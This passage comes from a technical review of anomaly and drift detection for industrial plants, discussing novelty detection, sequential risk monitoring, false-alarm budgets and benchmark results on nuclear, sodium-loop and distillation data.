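| **New data** | The loop carries 1,008 kW for the first time, and the production schedule is up to date. The model calculates 84°C, and the water is at 84°C. | Cooper Nuclear Station runs on three fans, a condition missing from the training data, and the model has no basis for its predictions. |

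The distillation column is the dangerous case because a distance detector raises no flag when the readings are familiar, and the plant can't compute a residual without an instrument that measures the purity continuously. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) describes this problem in soft sensors, models that estimate a quality, concentration or yield that the plant doesn't measure continuously. Their estimates can slowly drift from the real process after a feedstock change, maintenance or a new control policy.

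The table describes only the model. A plant fault can be present in any of the four combinations, even when the data are familiar and the model is sound, as was the case at Cooper before the first fan broke down.

The same new condition can also be harmless for one model and not for another. A heat balance extends correctly to 1,008 kW. A similarity-based model with no stored snapshot above 80°C can't predict more than 80°C, so its prediction would be 4°C too low. Because the readings are identical in both cases, a detector that uses only the readings can't show which model is safe to use.

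### Looking for wrong outputs instead of unfamiliar inputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should try to catch the model's errors, and that detecting unfamiliar data is a poor substitute. A novelty detector makes the model less available when it rejects correct predictions on new data, and less safe when it accepts wrong predictions on familiar data. The boundary of "familiar" is also arbitrary. When the researchers brightened a set of test images, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, and it isn't obvious whether the brightened images should count as new.

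They tested the argument on image classifiers by simulating a perfect novelty detector, which they could do because they knew where every image came from. In 18 tests, the new images showed things outside the classifier's classes. In most of these, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors occurred on familiar images. It missed more when the new images were blurred or deliberately manipulated versions of familiar ones, and it also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

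The share of errors that a novelty detector misses depends on how much of the data is new, and a plant may spend nearly all its time in familiar conditions. If the model is wrong in 1% of 990 familiar hours and in half of 10 new hours, it makes about 10 errors in familiar conditions and 5 in new ones. A perfect novelty detector would catch only about a third of these errors and would also flag five hours in which the model was right.

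Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers can keep existing detector designs but should judge them by the errors they catch. They also recommend fitting the detector only to training examples that the model gets right. For one simple detector, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% with almost no loss of precision. When fitting a detector at a plant, engineers could similarly leave out periods when the model predicted badly.

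*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection, that detectors built on a classifier don't measure whether data are new. Some measure whether the network's internal features are unusual, and others measure how uncertain the network is about which of its trained classes applies. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance gave a dog a higher novelty score than a familiar image only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The network had never needed the features that separate dogs from cats. OpenMax can miss a new plant fault for the same reason.

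They add that many users would rather have a model that stays accurate under mild changes than one that flags them, and these aims can conflict. When they trained a network to give uncertain predictions on unusual images, it detected most new classes better, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%. A plant model trained this way might become unreliable at slightly higher power, where an ordinary model would have stayed reliable.

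Detecting wrong outputs is better than detecting novelty, but errors often can't be observed when they occur. Guérin and colleagues had the correct label for every image, whereas the operator of the distillation column waits hours for a laboratory result. A distance score is available immediately, so a novelty flag is still useful, as long as the operator takes it to mean that nobody has checked the model under these conditions, not that the model is wrong.

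### Measuring the error on hidden data

A monitor can sometimes estimate the model's error without waiting for a true answer. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (Darabi, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor for a network that estimates how a radio channel distorts a signal. Transmitters send known signals, called pilots, to help with this task. The researchers hid a quarter of the pilots from the network and compared its estimates with the measurements at those points. They also compared this monitor with two that check the data for changes. The table gives the share of simulated time windows in which each monitor raised an alarm. In harmful windows, the network's squared error was at least 1.5 times its reference level, and in benign windows it was at most 1.2 times that level.

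| Monitor | Alarms in harmful windows | Alarms in benign windows |
|---|---|---|
| Error on hidden pilots | 82% | 9% |
| Change in the network's internal activity | 58% | 34% |
| Change in the inputs | 38% | 31% |

Averaging over five windows improved the error monitor to 96% and 8%. But it raised the other two monitors' alarm rates in benign conditions to 60% and 53%, presumably because averaging makes any persistent change easier to detect, whether or not it is harmful.

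The researchers had to hide the pilots for the test to work. When they scored the network and a conventional method on pilots that both had already used, the conventional method nearly always looked better, including in 39 of the 40 conditions in which the network was in fact more accurate. An autoencoder has a similar problem when it receives the reading it has to reconstruct. Plant engineers could leave one sensor out of the model's inputs and predict its reading from the others. This would be less reliable than the radio test, because a plant sensor can drift, whereas the simulated pilots had only random noise.

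The radio study also shows why the definition of harmless novelty has to cover the effect on the advice as well as the size of the model's error. When the system always chose the method with the smaller total error, the receiver failed to decode 33 to 39% of the data blocks, compared with 16 to 17% when it used the conventional method throughout. The network's errors were smaller in total but did more damage to decoding. Similarly, a plant model can have a small average error that is concentrated in the one temperature a recommendation depends on.

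### Sequential tests for harmful change

If true answers do arrive, even late, a statistical test can show whether the model has become worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed one that ignores harmless changes. It has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of loss between 0 and 1. For a temperature forecast, it could be 1 if the forecast is more than 2°C off and 0 otherwise. The average loss is then the error rate.
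2. Before putting the model into service, check it on data with known answers and calculate an upper bound, U, on its error rate.
3. In service, update a lower bound, L, on the average error rate so far whenever a true answer arrives.
4. Raise an alarm when L > U + ε, where ε is the increase that the engineers are willing to tolerate.

Suppose the model gets 4% of 1,000 test forecasts wrong, and sampling uncertainty adds 2.5 percentage points, so U is 6.5%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the test raises an alarm when L exceeds 11.5%. If the plant enters a new condition but the error rate stays near 4%, an alarm is very unlikely, even if the readings look strange.

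The engineers choose the maximum probability of ever raising a false alarm. An ordinary confidence bound doesn't guarantee this maximum if the software recalculates the bound after every answer. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the false-alarm rate with such a bound soon exceeded the intended 10%. Their test uses wider bounds that remain valid at every step, but it assumes that the data points are independent, which plant data usually aren't.

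Averaging over the whole period of service makes the test slow to detect a rise in error after a long good record. If the model's error rate is 4% for 1,000 checks and 20% from then on, the true average takes another 883 checks to pass 11.5%. Starting a new test at every step avoids this delay, but the guarantee then covers the average time between false alarms instead of the lifetime probability of a false alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related method to harmful changes, with a delay that shortens as the increase in error grows. Some loss of speed is unavoidable with a lifetime limit on false alarms, since *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* shows that any detector with such a limit must become more cautious the longer it runs.

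Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, monitor the current error rate using the gambler from the martingale test. The gambler now bets that the error rate is above the permitted level, and each true answer multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(z − ε)

Here z is the loss, ε now stands for the permitted error rate, and λ sets the size of the bet. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 2, a wrong prediction multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and a correct one by 0.8. If exactly 10% of predictions are wrong, the average factor is 1 and the bet is fair. Raising an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 keeps the lifetime probability of a false alarm at or below 5%. The wealth typically reaches 20 after about 11 checks if the error rate jumps to 40% at the start, and after about 109 if it jumps to 20%.

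For hourly forecasts, 109 checks take four and a half days. For a diagnosis that somebody confirms once a week, they take two years.

### Doing without most of the true answers

Several methods try to shorten this wait. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict from the inputs where the first is likely to be wrong, and track how often it predicts a large error. The second model only has to rank cases roughly by likely error. On four public datasets, it explained less than 30% of the variation in the error but identified 40 to 90% of the high-error cases. The guarantee against false alarms requires that the second model doesn't wrongly flag more cases in service than it did in testing. The researchers don't claim this always holds.

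Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, briefly retrain part of a model to contradict its original predictions on a new batch of data while staying correct on a set with known answers. If it can do both easily, the new batch probably lies outside what the model has learned. On 14 datasets, this method matched or beat 15 existing detectors at catching harmful changes and raised fewer false alarms on harmless ones. However, their proof covers only extreme changes, and its central condition didn't hold on any of the ten datasets where they checked it.

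Neither method would help with the distillation column. If the new impurity doesn't change any of the inputs, it doesn't change any score computed from the inputs and the model's output either, so detecting the error requires at least some true values of the quantity the model predicts.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true answers with many estimated ones. A second model estimates the answers for all cases, and the true answers correct its bias. Suppose the estimated answers imply an error rate of 10% on the unchecked cases and 8% on the checked cases, where the true rate is 12%. The corrected estimate is 10% + (12% − 8%) = 14%. This estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, but a poor model makes it noisier.

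In a test on images with gradually increasing noise, the researchers used one true answer and 15 estimated ones at each step. The classifier's average error passed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for a method using only true answers. A method using no true answers raised no alarm during the run. The gain is modest, and the researchers had accepted a 25% probability of ever raising a false alarm. Operators of a nuclear or chemical plant might want a much lower probability, which would delay the alarm further.

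### What serves as the true answer in a plant

Operators can check a temperature forecast against the next measurement within minutes. Checking a soft sensor's estimate requires laboratory analysis, and according to *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, new sampling, analysis and retraining may take hours or days. Operators may be unable to confirm a diagnosis such as "worn bearing" until a crew opens the pump. They can never fully check a recommended action, because they see the result of the chosen action but not of the alternatives.

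If crews inspect equipment mainly after it is flagged, their findings are a biased sample of the diagnoses. A wrong diagnosis of "healthy" isn't counted as an error until the equipment breaks. A few inspections at random times would reduce this bias, though they cost money and may require a shutdown.

The next measurement is the quickest check on the model's forecast, but plant and sensor faults can shift it away from the healthy value. When a fan begins to fail, the drywell temperature departs from the forecast, and the test counts the difference as a model error.

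Engineers can sometimes estimate the harm from a change in the data before the true answers are known. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) apply an observed change to older data with known answers and measure how much worse the model performs. They distinguish a real change in the population from a fault in the software that prepares the data, because either can produce the same shift. In experiments with simulated faults, making this distinction generally improved the estimates. For example, an engineer who suspects that a thermometer reads 2°C too high could add 2°C to its archived readings and count how many past recommendations would have changed.

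### Four years later at Hope Creek

Data from the Hope Creek nuclear plant in New Jersey show how a detector trained on data from one year performs in another. Four pumps in the plant's circulating-water system draw water from a cooling tower's basin to cool the condensers below the turbine. A screen at each pump holds back debris. In *Robust Fault Detection with One-Class Training*, Ifeanyi and Coble tried to detect fouling of the screen on pump A. They used hourly readings of 69 signals, cut into ten-day samples from the first five months of 2014 and 2018. There were 23 healthy samples and 7 with fouling from 2014, and 18 healthy and 4 with fouling from 2018. Operating conditions differed between the two years, so healthy data from 2018 were partly new to a detector trained on 2014.

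They compared PCA, an autoencoder and a third method they call deep centred embedding. Its network converts each ten-day sample into a short list of numbers and learns to place all healthy samples close to one central point. The distance from that point is the anomaly score. All three methods learned from healthy samples alone and performed very well on unseen samples from the same year as the training data.

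When the researchers trained the methods on data from 2014 and tested them on data from 2018, PCA did worst. The autoencoder classified most healthy samples correctly but had trouble detecting the fouling. Only the embedding method separated healthy samples from fouling samples perfectly, and the researchers had to adjust its threshold first.

With that adjustment, the result shows that the fouled samples still lay farther from the centre than the healthy ones, but not that a threshold set in 2014 would have worked in 2018. An operator in 2018 would have had to choose a new threshold without knowing which samples were fouled. The numbers are also very small. A detector that catches four out of four faults could have a true detection rate as low as 47%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

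The choice of samples may also have made the task easier. Each fouled sample covers the five days before the screen was cleaned and the five days after, while the healthy samples come from periods without maintenance. The detectors could therefore have responded to signs of the cleaning itself, such as a stopped pump. A test using only the days before the cleaning would be more convincing and would show whether the detectors can give a warning.

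### Adapting to new operating conditions

*A Robust Anomaly Detection System for Nuclear Power Plants* (Kim and Zhang, 2025) simulates 239 plant variables under changing environmental conditions and compares four reconstruction models at several levels of malfunction. Simulation can show how large a fault must be before a detector can distinguish it from a change in the weather, which is hard to learn from plant records because they rarely contain the same fault at several severities.

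Other researchers let the model adapt while it is in use. In *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked with gearboxes and motors whose load and speed vary. They point out that a fault can change the operating condition, so a method that removes every effect of load and speed may also remove part of the fault's signature. Machines also tend to stay healthy for a long time and then keep the same fault until somebody repairs them. A model that keeps learning from their data may fit the current state too closely and become worse at identifying the others.

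Their program keeps a frozen copy of the original model and updates a second copy. The frozen model assigns a diagnosis to each new sample. The second copy learns from the sample only if the frozen model is confident and its estimate of the operating condition is close to the average for recent samples. This produced more accurate diagnoses than the competing methods on both datasets. The safeguard works best against isolated mistakes. If the frozen model keeps confidently mistaking a new fault for normal operation, its estimates will be similar from one sample to the next, and the samples can pass both checks.

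Maintenance records could identify some of these cases. In the cooling loop, a note about the change to antifreeze would explain the four degrees better than any analysis of the temperatures. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* describes a program that adapts soft sensors. The program reads maintenance records, shift logs and a few process signals before it corrects an estimate, and it limits the size of the correction. When the evidence is contradictory or the plant has moved well outside its known range, it makes a smaller correction or uses the uncorrected estimate.

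### How retraining can absorb a fault

Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues warn that a program adapting to new data may also adapt to a failure. A simple calculation shows how large a fault can then grow without being flagged.

Suppose dirt builds up on a cooling coil at Cooper and raises a drywell temperature by 0.1°F a day. The detector's threshold is 3°F. Every seven days, the software refits the model so that its prediction matches the current temperature.

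| Day | Rise caused by the fault | Residual without refitting | Residual with weekly refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, just before the refit | 0.7°F | 0.7°F | 0.7°F |
| 31 | 3.1°F | 3.1°F | 0.3°F |
| 60 | 6.0°F | 6.0°F | 0.4°F |

Without refitting, the detector raises a flag on day 31. With weekly refitting, the residual never exceeds 0.7°F, even though the temperature rises 6°F in 60 days. Refitting to the average of the past week would let the residual reach about 1.05°F, still far below the threshold. In general, the largest residual is the daily drift multiplied by the number of days between refits. With weekly refitting and this threshold, the detector misses any steady drift slower than about 0.43°F a day, however long it lasts.

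A test that accumulates evidence over time, such as the sequential probability ratio test, could still catch the small weekly rises. But if the software resets the test and its baseline at each weekly refit, it discards the evidence from earlier weeks.

Experiments on other systems confirm that automatic updates need checking. In the worst phase of the radio simulations, continual retraining without a fallback made the squared error 25 to 45 times that of the better fixed method. The network that was never updated had up to 19 times that method's error, so updating made the worst case worse. Nguyen and colleagues found that a model designed to adapt to drift made results measurably worse on three of their 14 datasets. They recommend putting a detector ahead of any adaptation, partly to catch cases where the adaptation itself causes the problem.

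For the drywell, the simplest protection is to keep the original model running alongside the refitted one. After the refit on day 56, their predictions would differ by 5.6°F, even though the refitted model's residual is close to zero. It also helps to limit the total correction from refitting. With a limit of 2°F, the residual passes 3°F on day 51, later than without refitting but before the fault grows further.

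Both protections also react to harmless ageing, because a frozen model can't distinguish a dirty coil from a new pump with a slightly different flow. When the gap becomes large, someone has to inspect the equipment. If the coil is dirty, the crew should clean it and keep the old model.

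## False alarms and measured detection rates

A crew that opens a cooling coil and finds it clean has lost part of a shift. A detector with too many false alarms may cost more than it saves, so its detection rate means little unless its false-alarm rate is low enough for control room operators to tolerate.

### Three false alarms a day

A detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy samples, it raises about three false alarms a day, and at 1% it raises about 29. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) uses this conversion to set the false-alarm rate before looking at any results. The paper leaves each site to decide how many alarms its control room will tolerate.

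The workload from a given false-alarm rate depends on how often the detector makes a decision. The network that monitored the feedwater pump flagged 0.14% of normal hours. At one decision an hour, that is about 12 false alarms a year, but at one decision every 30 seconds the same rate would produce four a day.

Real faults are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a plant has one real event a year, and the detector has a 90% chance of catching it:

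false alarms per year = 2,880 × 365 × 0.001 ≈ 1,051

real alarms per year = 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

share of alarms that are real = 0.9 / (1,051 + 0.9) ≈ 1 in 1,200

Even with one real event a month, only about 1 in 98 alarms would be real. If there were one event a year, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below one in a million for half the alarms to be real.

For simplicity, this calculation counts every false flag as a separate alarm and the whole real event as one alarm, and it assumes a single detector whose false-alarm rate stays the same all year. In practice, a warm afternoon can produce fifty false flags in a row, which an operator would probably treat as one alarm.

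Many monitors reduce false alarms by requiring persistence, for example three flags in a row. The benefit depends on how strongly false flags cluster. In the table, the 0.1% rate and the 90% chance of catching the real event are unchanged, and each unbroken run of three or more flags counts as one alarm.

| Chance that the sample after a false flag is also flagged | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are real |
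|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent samples) | 0.001 | nearly all |
| 50% | 131 | 1 in 147 |
| 90% | 85 | 1 in 96 |

If samples were independent, persistence would reduce false alarms to about one in a thousand years. When flags cluster, it reduces the number of false alarms by a factor of only about 8 to 12. The 90% row has fewer alarms than the 50% row because the same false flags fall into fewer, longer runs. Persistence can also lower the detection rate, since an intermittent fault may never produce three flags in a row.

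### Eleven detectors on a simulator and a sodium loop

Blakely, a security researcher at Argonne, tested whether detectors that do well on a simulator also do well on a real installation at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The real installation is a test loop that circulates liquid sodium, a coolant for some reactor designs, and has 143 channels of recorded measurements and commands. The simulator models the Tennessee Eastman process and has 53 channels.

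The 11 detectors belong to four families. The classical detectors are T², PCA reconstruction, change-point detection and isolation forest, which looks for samples that a few random splits of the data can isolate. The neural detectors are an autoencoder and a forecasting network. Two "dependency" detectors look for broken statistical relations between channels, and three "causal" detectors are meant to learn which channels influence which.

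Blakely altered some of the channels in recordings of normal operation, using software. The nine alterations, or disturbances, imitate attacks, but several resemble ordinary faults, such as a drifting sensor or an oscillating flow. Each disturbance is defined by the roles of the instruments it affects, so the same design can run on both installations, and its size is scaled to each channel's range. Two of the nine could not run on the simulator because it lacks the equipment they need.

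Every disturbance comes in four tiers of severity. First-tier disturbances stay within the channel's ordinary variation, so they are hard for any method to detect. Second-tier disturbances are often far from normal operation but never leave the channel's permitted range, so a simple limit alarm can't catch them. Third-tier disturbances fall mostly at the ends of that range, and fourth-tier disturbances can go beyond it. Blakely focuses on the second tier because that is where a detector can add the most to a plant's existing alarms.

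The table gives the share of disturbed samples that the best detector in each family flagged at the second tier, with a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%.

| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, sodium loop | Neural, simulator | Neural, sodium loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Small setpoint changes that imitate an operator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
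| Control loop driven towards instability | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Related channels shifted together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Sensor becoming less precise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Earlier readings replayed as live data | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Several thermocouples shifted together | – | 1.00 | – | 0.12 |
| Sensors pinned to a fixed value | – | 1.00 | – | 0.10 |

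The average detection rate for these disturbances fell from 49% to 4% among the seven neural detectors that ran on both installations. On the sodium loop, they exceeded 10% on only four of the nine disturbances, and never by much. The classical family's rate fell from 86% to 72%, entirely because of the oscillating flow. Blakely doesn't establish why detection was lower on the real loop.

The other two families of detectors also did worse on the sodium loop than on the simulator. The dependency detectors flagged at least 84% of samples for five of the seven disturbances on the simulator, but detected only the loss of precision on the loop. The causal detectors flagged at least 83% of samples for six disturbances on the simulator, but on the loop they flagged 100% for two disturbances and 65% for a third.

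The table somewhat overstates how well the classical detectors perform because it uses the best of four for each disturbance. An operator who doesn't know which disturbance is coming would have to run all four, which together could raise up to 12 false alarms a day. The neural family has only two detectors, so it had fewer chances of a good score.

All the detectors missed the replayed data. This is unsurprising because replayed readings are real readings from a healthy period, so their values and relations to one another can look entirely normal.

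The results also show why an average over all thresholds can mislead. Researchers often report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a disturbed sample gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one. For the pinned sensors on the sodium loop, the autoencoder had a high AUC of 0.97. But when the threshold was set so that only 0.1% of normal samples exceeded it, neither neural detector flagged more than about a tenth of the disturbed samples.

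An operator may still catch an event when the detector flags only a small share of its samples. If an oscillation lasts an hour, a 6% detection rate produces about seven flags in 120 samples, compared with about one every eight hours in healthy operation. If the samples are independent, a rule that requires three flags in a row has only about a 2% chance of catching the oscillation. A rule that requires any three flags within an hour would catch it about 98% of the time, with about six or seven false alarms a year. Both rules would perform differently if flags cluster, but the way software combines flags can matter as much as the detector.

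The number of false alarms also depends on how often a detector produces a score. Some detectors score a whole window of readings at a time, and the forecasting network produced only about one score for every 20 from a detector that scores each sample. At the same 0.1% false alarm rate, it would raise roughly one false alarm a week instead of three a day. Comparing the detectors at equal percentages is therefore fair by that measure, but it somewhat understates how well the forecasting network does on workload, since it would raise fewer alarms to check.

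Blakely also tested a simple limit alarm on the sodium loop. It raised no false alarms. For pinned sensors, it detected none of the affected samples at the first two tiers, 67% at the third and 83% at the fourth. For oscillating flow, it detected 19% at the fourth tier and none at the lower tiers. A limit alarm that raises few false alarms is worth keeping, but disturbances that stay within the limits still require a separate detector.

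### Does the ranking carry over?

A simulator might still help engineers choose a detector, even if it can't predict the detection rate. Blakely ranked the detectors on each installation and compared the rankings. At the 0.1% rate, about 22% of detector pairs changed order. The agreement between the rankings was positive for each of the seven shared disturbances, but its statistical significance depended on how Blakely combined the results, so Blakely claims only a positive association.

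The ranking of detectors changed more between disturbances on one installation than between installations. An engineer choosing a detector should therefore test it on many kinds of fault. A simulator is useful for shortlisting detectors, but the engineer still has to measure detection and false-alarm rates at the plant.

### Constant offsets and frozen sensors

Change-point detection had two blind spots. Blakely's version scores how much a channel changes from one sample to the next, how much that change varies, and how widely recent readings scatter. It does not compare readings with the channel's expected level.

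Suppose a healthy thermometer reads 80.0, 80.2 and 79.9°C, so the changes are +0.2 and −0.3. If it read 4°C too high, it would give 84.0, 84.2 and 83.9°C, with the same changes. The detector can flag the jump when the error begins, but afterwards it cannot distinguish the faulty readings from healthy ones. On the sodium loop, its AUC for related channels shifted together was 0.500, equivalent to guessing, at all four tiers.

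Frozen sensors are even harder for this method to detect. A healthy sensor's readings always contain some noise, while a frozen sensor's don't change at all, so the detector tends to give the frozen sensor a lower anomaly score. Its AUC for frozen sensors was 0.440 to 0.447, slightly worse than guessing, whereas PCA reconstruction separated them from normal data almost perfectly.

Change-point detection did very well on four other disturbances, so these results are a reason to pair it with a detector that checks levels rather than discard it. Two detectors that both measure rates of change could miss the same disturbances, and an average score over many disturbances might hide this.

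### Limits of the sodium-loop comparison

The simulated installation is a chemical process and the real one is a sodium loop, so the drop in detection could come partly from the difference between the processes. Blakely altered only temperatures, pressures, flows, levels and related commands, never the chemical composition, which reduced this problem but couldn't remove it. Comparing the sodium loop with a simulator of the same loop would be a cleaner test.

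Almost all the data come from steady operation. Blakely's software divided the sodium-loop record into 2,796 segments and classified 96.4% as steady and 3.4% as transient. It found no startups or shutdowns. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about detection during large changes of operating mode.

The disturbances are synthetic as well. When Blakely changed a valve command in the recording, the controller couldn't respond and the downstream readings didn't change. In a real plant, the response could give the detector more evidence or hide the original deviation. The disturbances also didn't adapt to the detectors, and an attacker who could test a disturbance against the detector first would probably be harder to catch.

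As in the feedwater-pump study, the true false-alarm rate may be higher than the reported one, because Blakely set the thresholds on data used to train the detectors. The difference may be larger for a flexible neural network than for PCA. If the true rate on new healthy data were 0.5%, the operator would get 14 false alarms a day instead of three. Testing the detectors on data from a later period, not used in training, would show whether the true rate is higher.

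Each detector also had a single configuration for both installations. The neural detectors were not tuned, and the autoencoder's results varied noticeably with its random starting values. The autoencoder, the forecasting network, PCA reconstruction and change-point detection average the scores of the 30 most unusual channels, which is more than half the channels on the simulator but only about a fifth on the sodium loop. The causal detectors and one of the dependency detectors used no more than 30 channels on either installation. A tuned neural detector might do better on the sodium loop.

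### Thirty methods on pilot distillation data

*Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, by Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), covers a much wider range of methods, 26 based on deep learning and four classical. They gave each method up to 24 hours of computing time, including tuning. They compared results on the Tennessee Eastman simulator with results on a pilot distillation plant in Straubing, Germany, which can process about five tonnes a year.

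The pilot data belong to a larger collection that Wagner, Hartung and colleagues (2025) present in *NoBOOM*. The collection also includes data from laboratory plants and from a running process at the chemical company BASF, although confidentiality limits what the researchers can disclose about the BASF process. They describe it as the first collection of real chemical process data for testing anomaly detectors.

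Muraleedharan, Ferre and colleagues (2025) produced the pilot data described in *Experimental time series data with and without anomalies* by running the plant with water, with a mixture of butanol and water, and with a reactive mixture used to make a fuel additive called OME. Some anomalies happened on their own, and the researchers caused others, for example by partly closing a feed valve to imitate a blockage or by loosening the pipes to a level sensor.

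Hartung and colleagues measured performance mainly with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. F1 is high only if precision and the detection rate are both high. As a rough yardstick, the last column of the table gives the ordinary F1 score of a detector that flags every sample. If a share s of the samples is anomalous, this score is 2s/(1 + s).

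| Data | Anomalous share of test data | Average F1 of the 30 methods | Best F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 25% | 0.428 | 0.531 | 0.40 |
| Butanol and water | 41% | 0.538 | 0.624 | 0.58 |
| OME | 36% | 0.629 | 0.718 | 0.53 |

The same methods averaged an F1 score of 0.859 on the simulator, where the best reached 0.911, but averaged 0.532 over the three pilot datasets. On butanol and water, the average method did worse than flagging everything would. The comparison with flagging everything isn't exact, because Hartung and colleagues used a version of F1 that scores overlapping periods instead of single samples, but it shows how weak the pilot results are.

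Scores on the simulator may be inflated for the same reason. In a typical simulated run, five samples in six are faulty, so a detector that flagged every sample would have an F1 of 0.91, about as high as the best of the 30 methods. If the simulator test data had a similar mix of faulty and healthy samples, part of the fall from 0.859 to 0.532 comes from the difference in mix. A detector that catches 80% of faulty samples and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones would score 0.88 on such a run but only 0.76 on the water data. Hartung and colleagues also cite a study in which an untrained neural network scored above 0.93 on the simulator.

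None of these scores shows that a detector would keep alarms to a tolerable number. The best pilot result was an F1 of 0.718 on the OME data. If precision and detection rate were both 0.718, the detector would wrongly flag about 16% of healthy samples, or some 460 a day at one sample every 30 seconds. Other combinations give the same F1, but the example shows that a detector with a respectable score can still raise far more than three false alarms a day.

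Hartung and colleagues attribute the lower pilot scores to three features of real plants. Faults develop gradually, sensor noise is 5 to 20 times higher than in the simulator, and controllers partly hide a fault by compensating for it, as in the simulated acetone plant. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) also notes that the simulator's data remain essentially deterministic even with added noise.

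These explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't separate their effects. Hartung and colleagues also rule out errors in the labels because they know when each anomaly started and ended. That is true of the anomalies they caused, but Muraleedharan and colleagues relied on visual inspection and the operator's experience for those that occurred naturally, which leaves room for mistakes. Normal operation in this plant includes spikes, drifts and oscillations that can look like faults.

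Hartung and colleagues report that 20% of the water training samples and 24% of the butanol ones were anomalous, but Muraleedharan and colleagues describe the training runs as free of anomalies. If the models treated anomalous samples as healthy during training, they would be worse at detecting similar faults.

### The case for simple detectors

In Blakely's comparison, the classical detectors clearly beat the neural ones on the sodium loop. Hartung and colleagues conclude that deep learning consistently outperforms classical methods on real data. But in the abstract of their supplement, posted four months earlier, they write that simple techniques such as PCA often match or outperform more complex models.

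The scores in the supplement to *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* help explain the difference. The paper gives the best deep method a mean F1 of 0.624 and the best classical method 0.562, but the deep figure uses the best deep method for each dataset, while the classical figure uses one method throughout. The best single deep method, a forecasting network, averaged 0.590. Choosing the best classical method for each dataset would give an average of 0.572. The deep methods therefore lead by about 0.03 when each side uses a single method and about 0.05 when each side uses its best method for each dataset. The paper also compared 26 deep methods with only four classical ones, which gave the deep group more chances to include a high scorer.

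The forecasting network with the best average on the pilot data ranked 28th of 30 on the simulator. It ranked first on water and butanol but 28th on OME, so an engineer couldn't safely choose it for another plant based on its average. PCA was less erratic and averaged 0.545 on the pilot data. The classical family had the highest average of the six families by area under the precision–recall curve, which covers all thresholds.

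Rankings can change with the measure even on a single dataset. Hartung, Franks and colleagues concluded from an earlier benchmark on the simulator that reconstruction methods, such as autoencoders, were the best choice. On the pilot data, this family had the lowest average F1, partly because two of its eight members did very badly. In *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, Wagner, Nair and colleagues analysed 37 existing measures and proved that none has all the properties they consider desirable.

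A classical detector that compares levels, such as PCA, is a sensible starting point for steady operation. It is easier to inspect than a learned detector, and Blakely got the same AUC with it whatever the random starting values. A plant should take on the work of training and requalifying a learned detector only if it catches additional faults at the same total number of false alarms. The modest lead of learned methods in Hartung's benchmark is a reason to try them, but it doesn't show that they would meet this standard.

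### Startup and other transitions

The argument for a learned detector is stronger when the plant is changing. Suppose the cooling loop takes an hour to warm from 20°C to 80°C during startup. A PCA model fitted to steady operation at 80°C could flag nearly all 120 samples from that hour. Adding startup data to the training set would reduce the false flags, but PCA would then treat almost any temperature between 20°C and 80°C as normal. It might not flag a loop that is already at 80°C after ten minutes, when it should be at 30°C.

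A model that accounts for the sequence of readings could learn the normal path through startup and recognise that a reading of 80°C has come too early. Blakely predicts that this kind of flexibility would make learned detectors better than classical ones at plants that spend much of their time in transition.

Neither study tests this prediction. The sodium-loop record contained no startups, and Muraleedharan and colleagues removed startup and shutdown from the pilot data. Learned detectors also need many examples. A reactor that starts up twice a year provides only 20 startups in a decade, and its equipment may change during that time. Simulation could supply more, but engineers would then depend on the simulator matching the plant in the conditions where they have the least data.

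A batch plant that starts a new run every day is a better candidate because it can collect hundreds of examples in a year. Engineers could also adapt simple methods to transitions by dividing the startup into stages and fitting a separate PCA model to each, or by comparing the temperature with its expected value at each minute. A useful trial would compare these methods with a learned detector on later startups whose data was not used to develop any of them, and allow each the same number of false alarms per startup.

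## Failures and model errors that raise no flag

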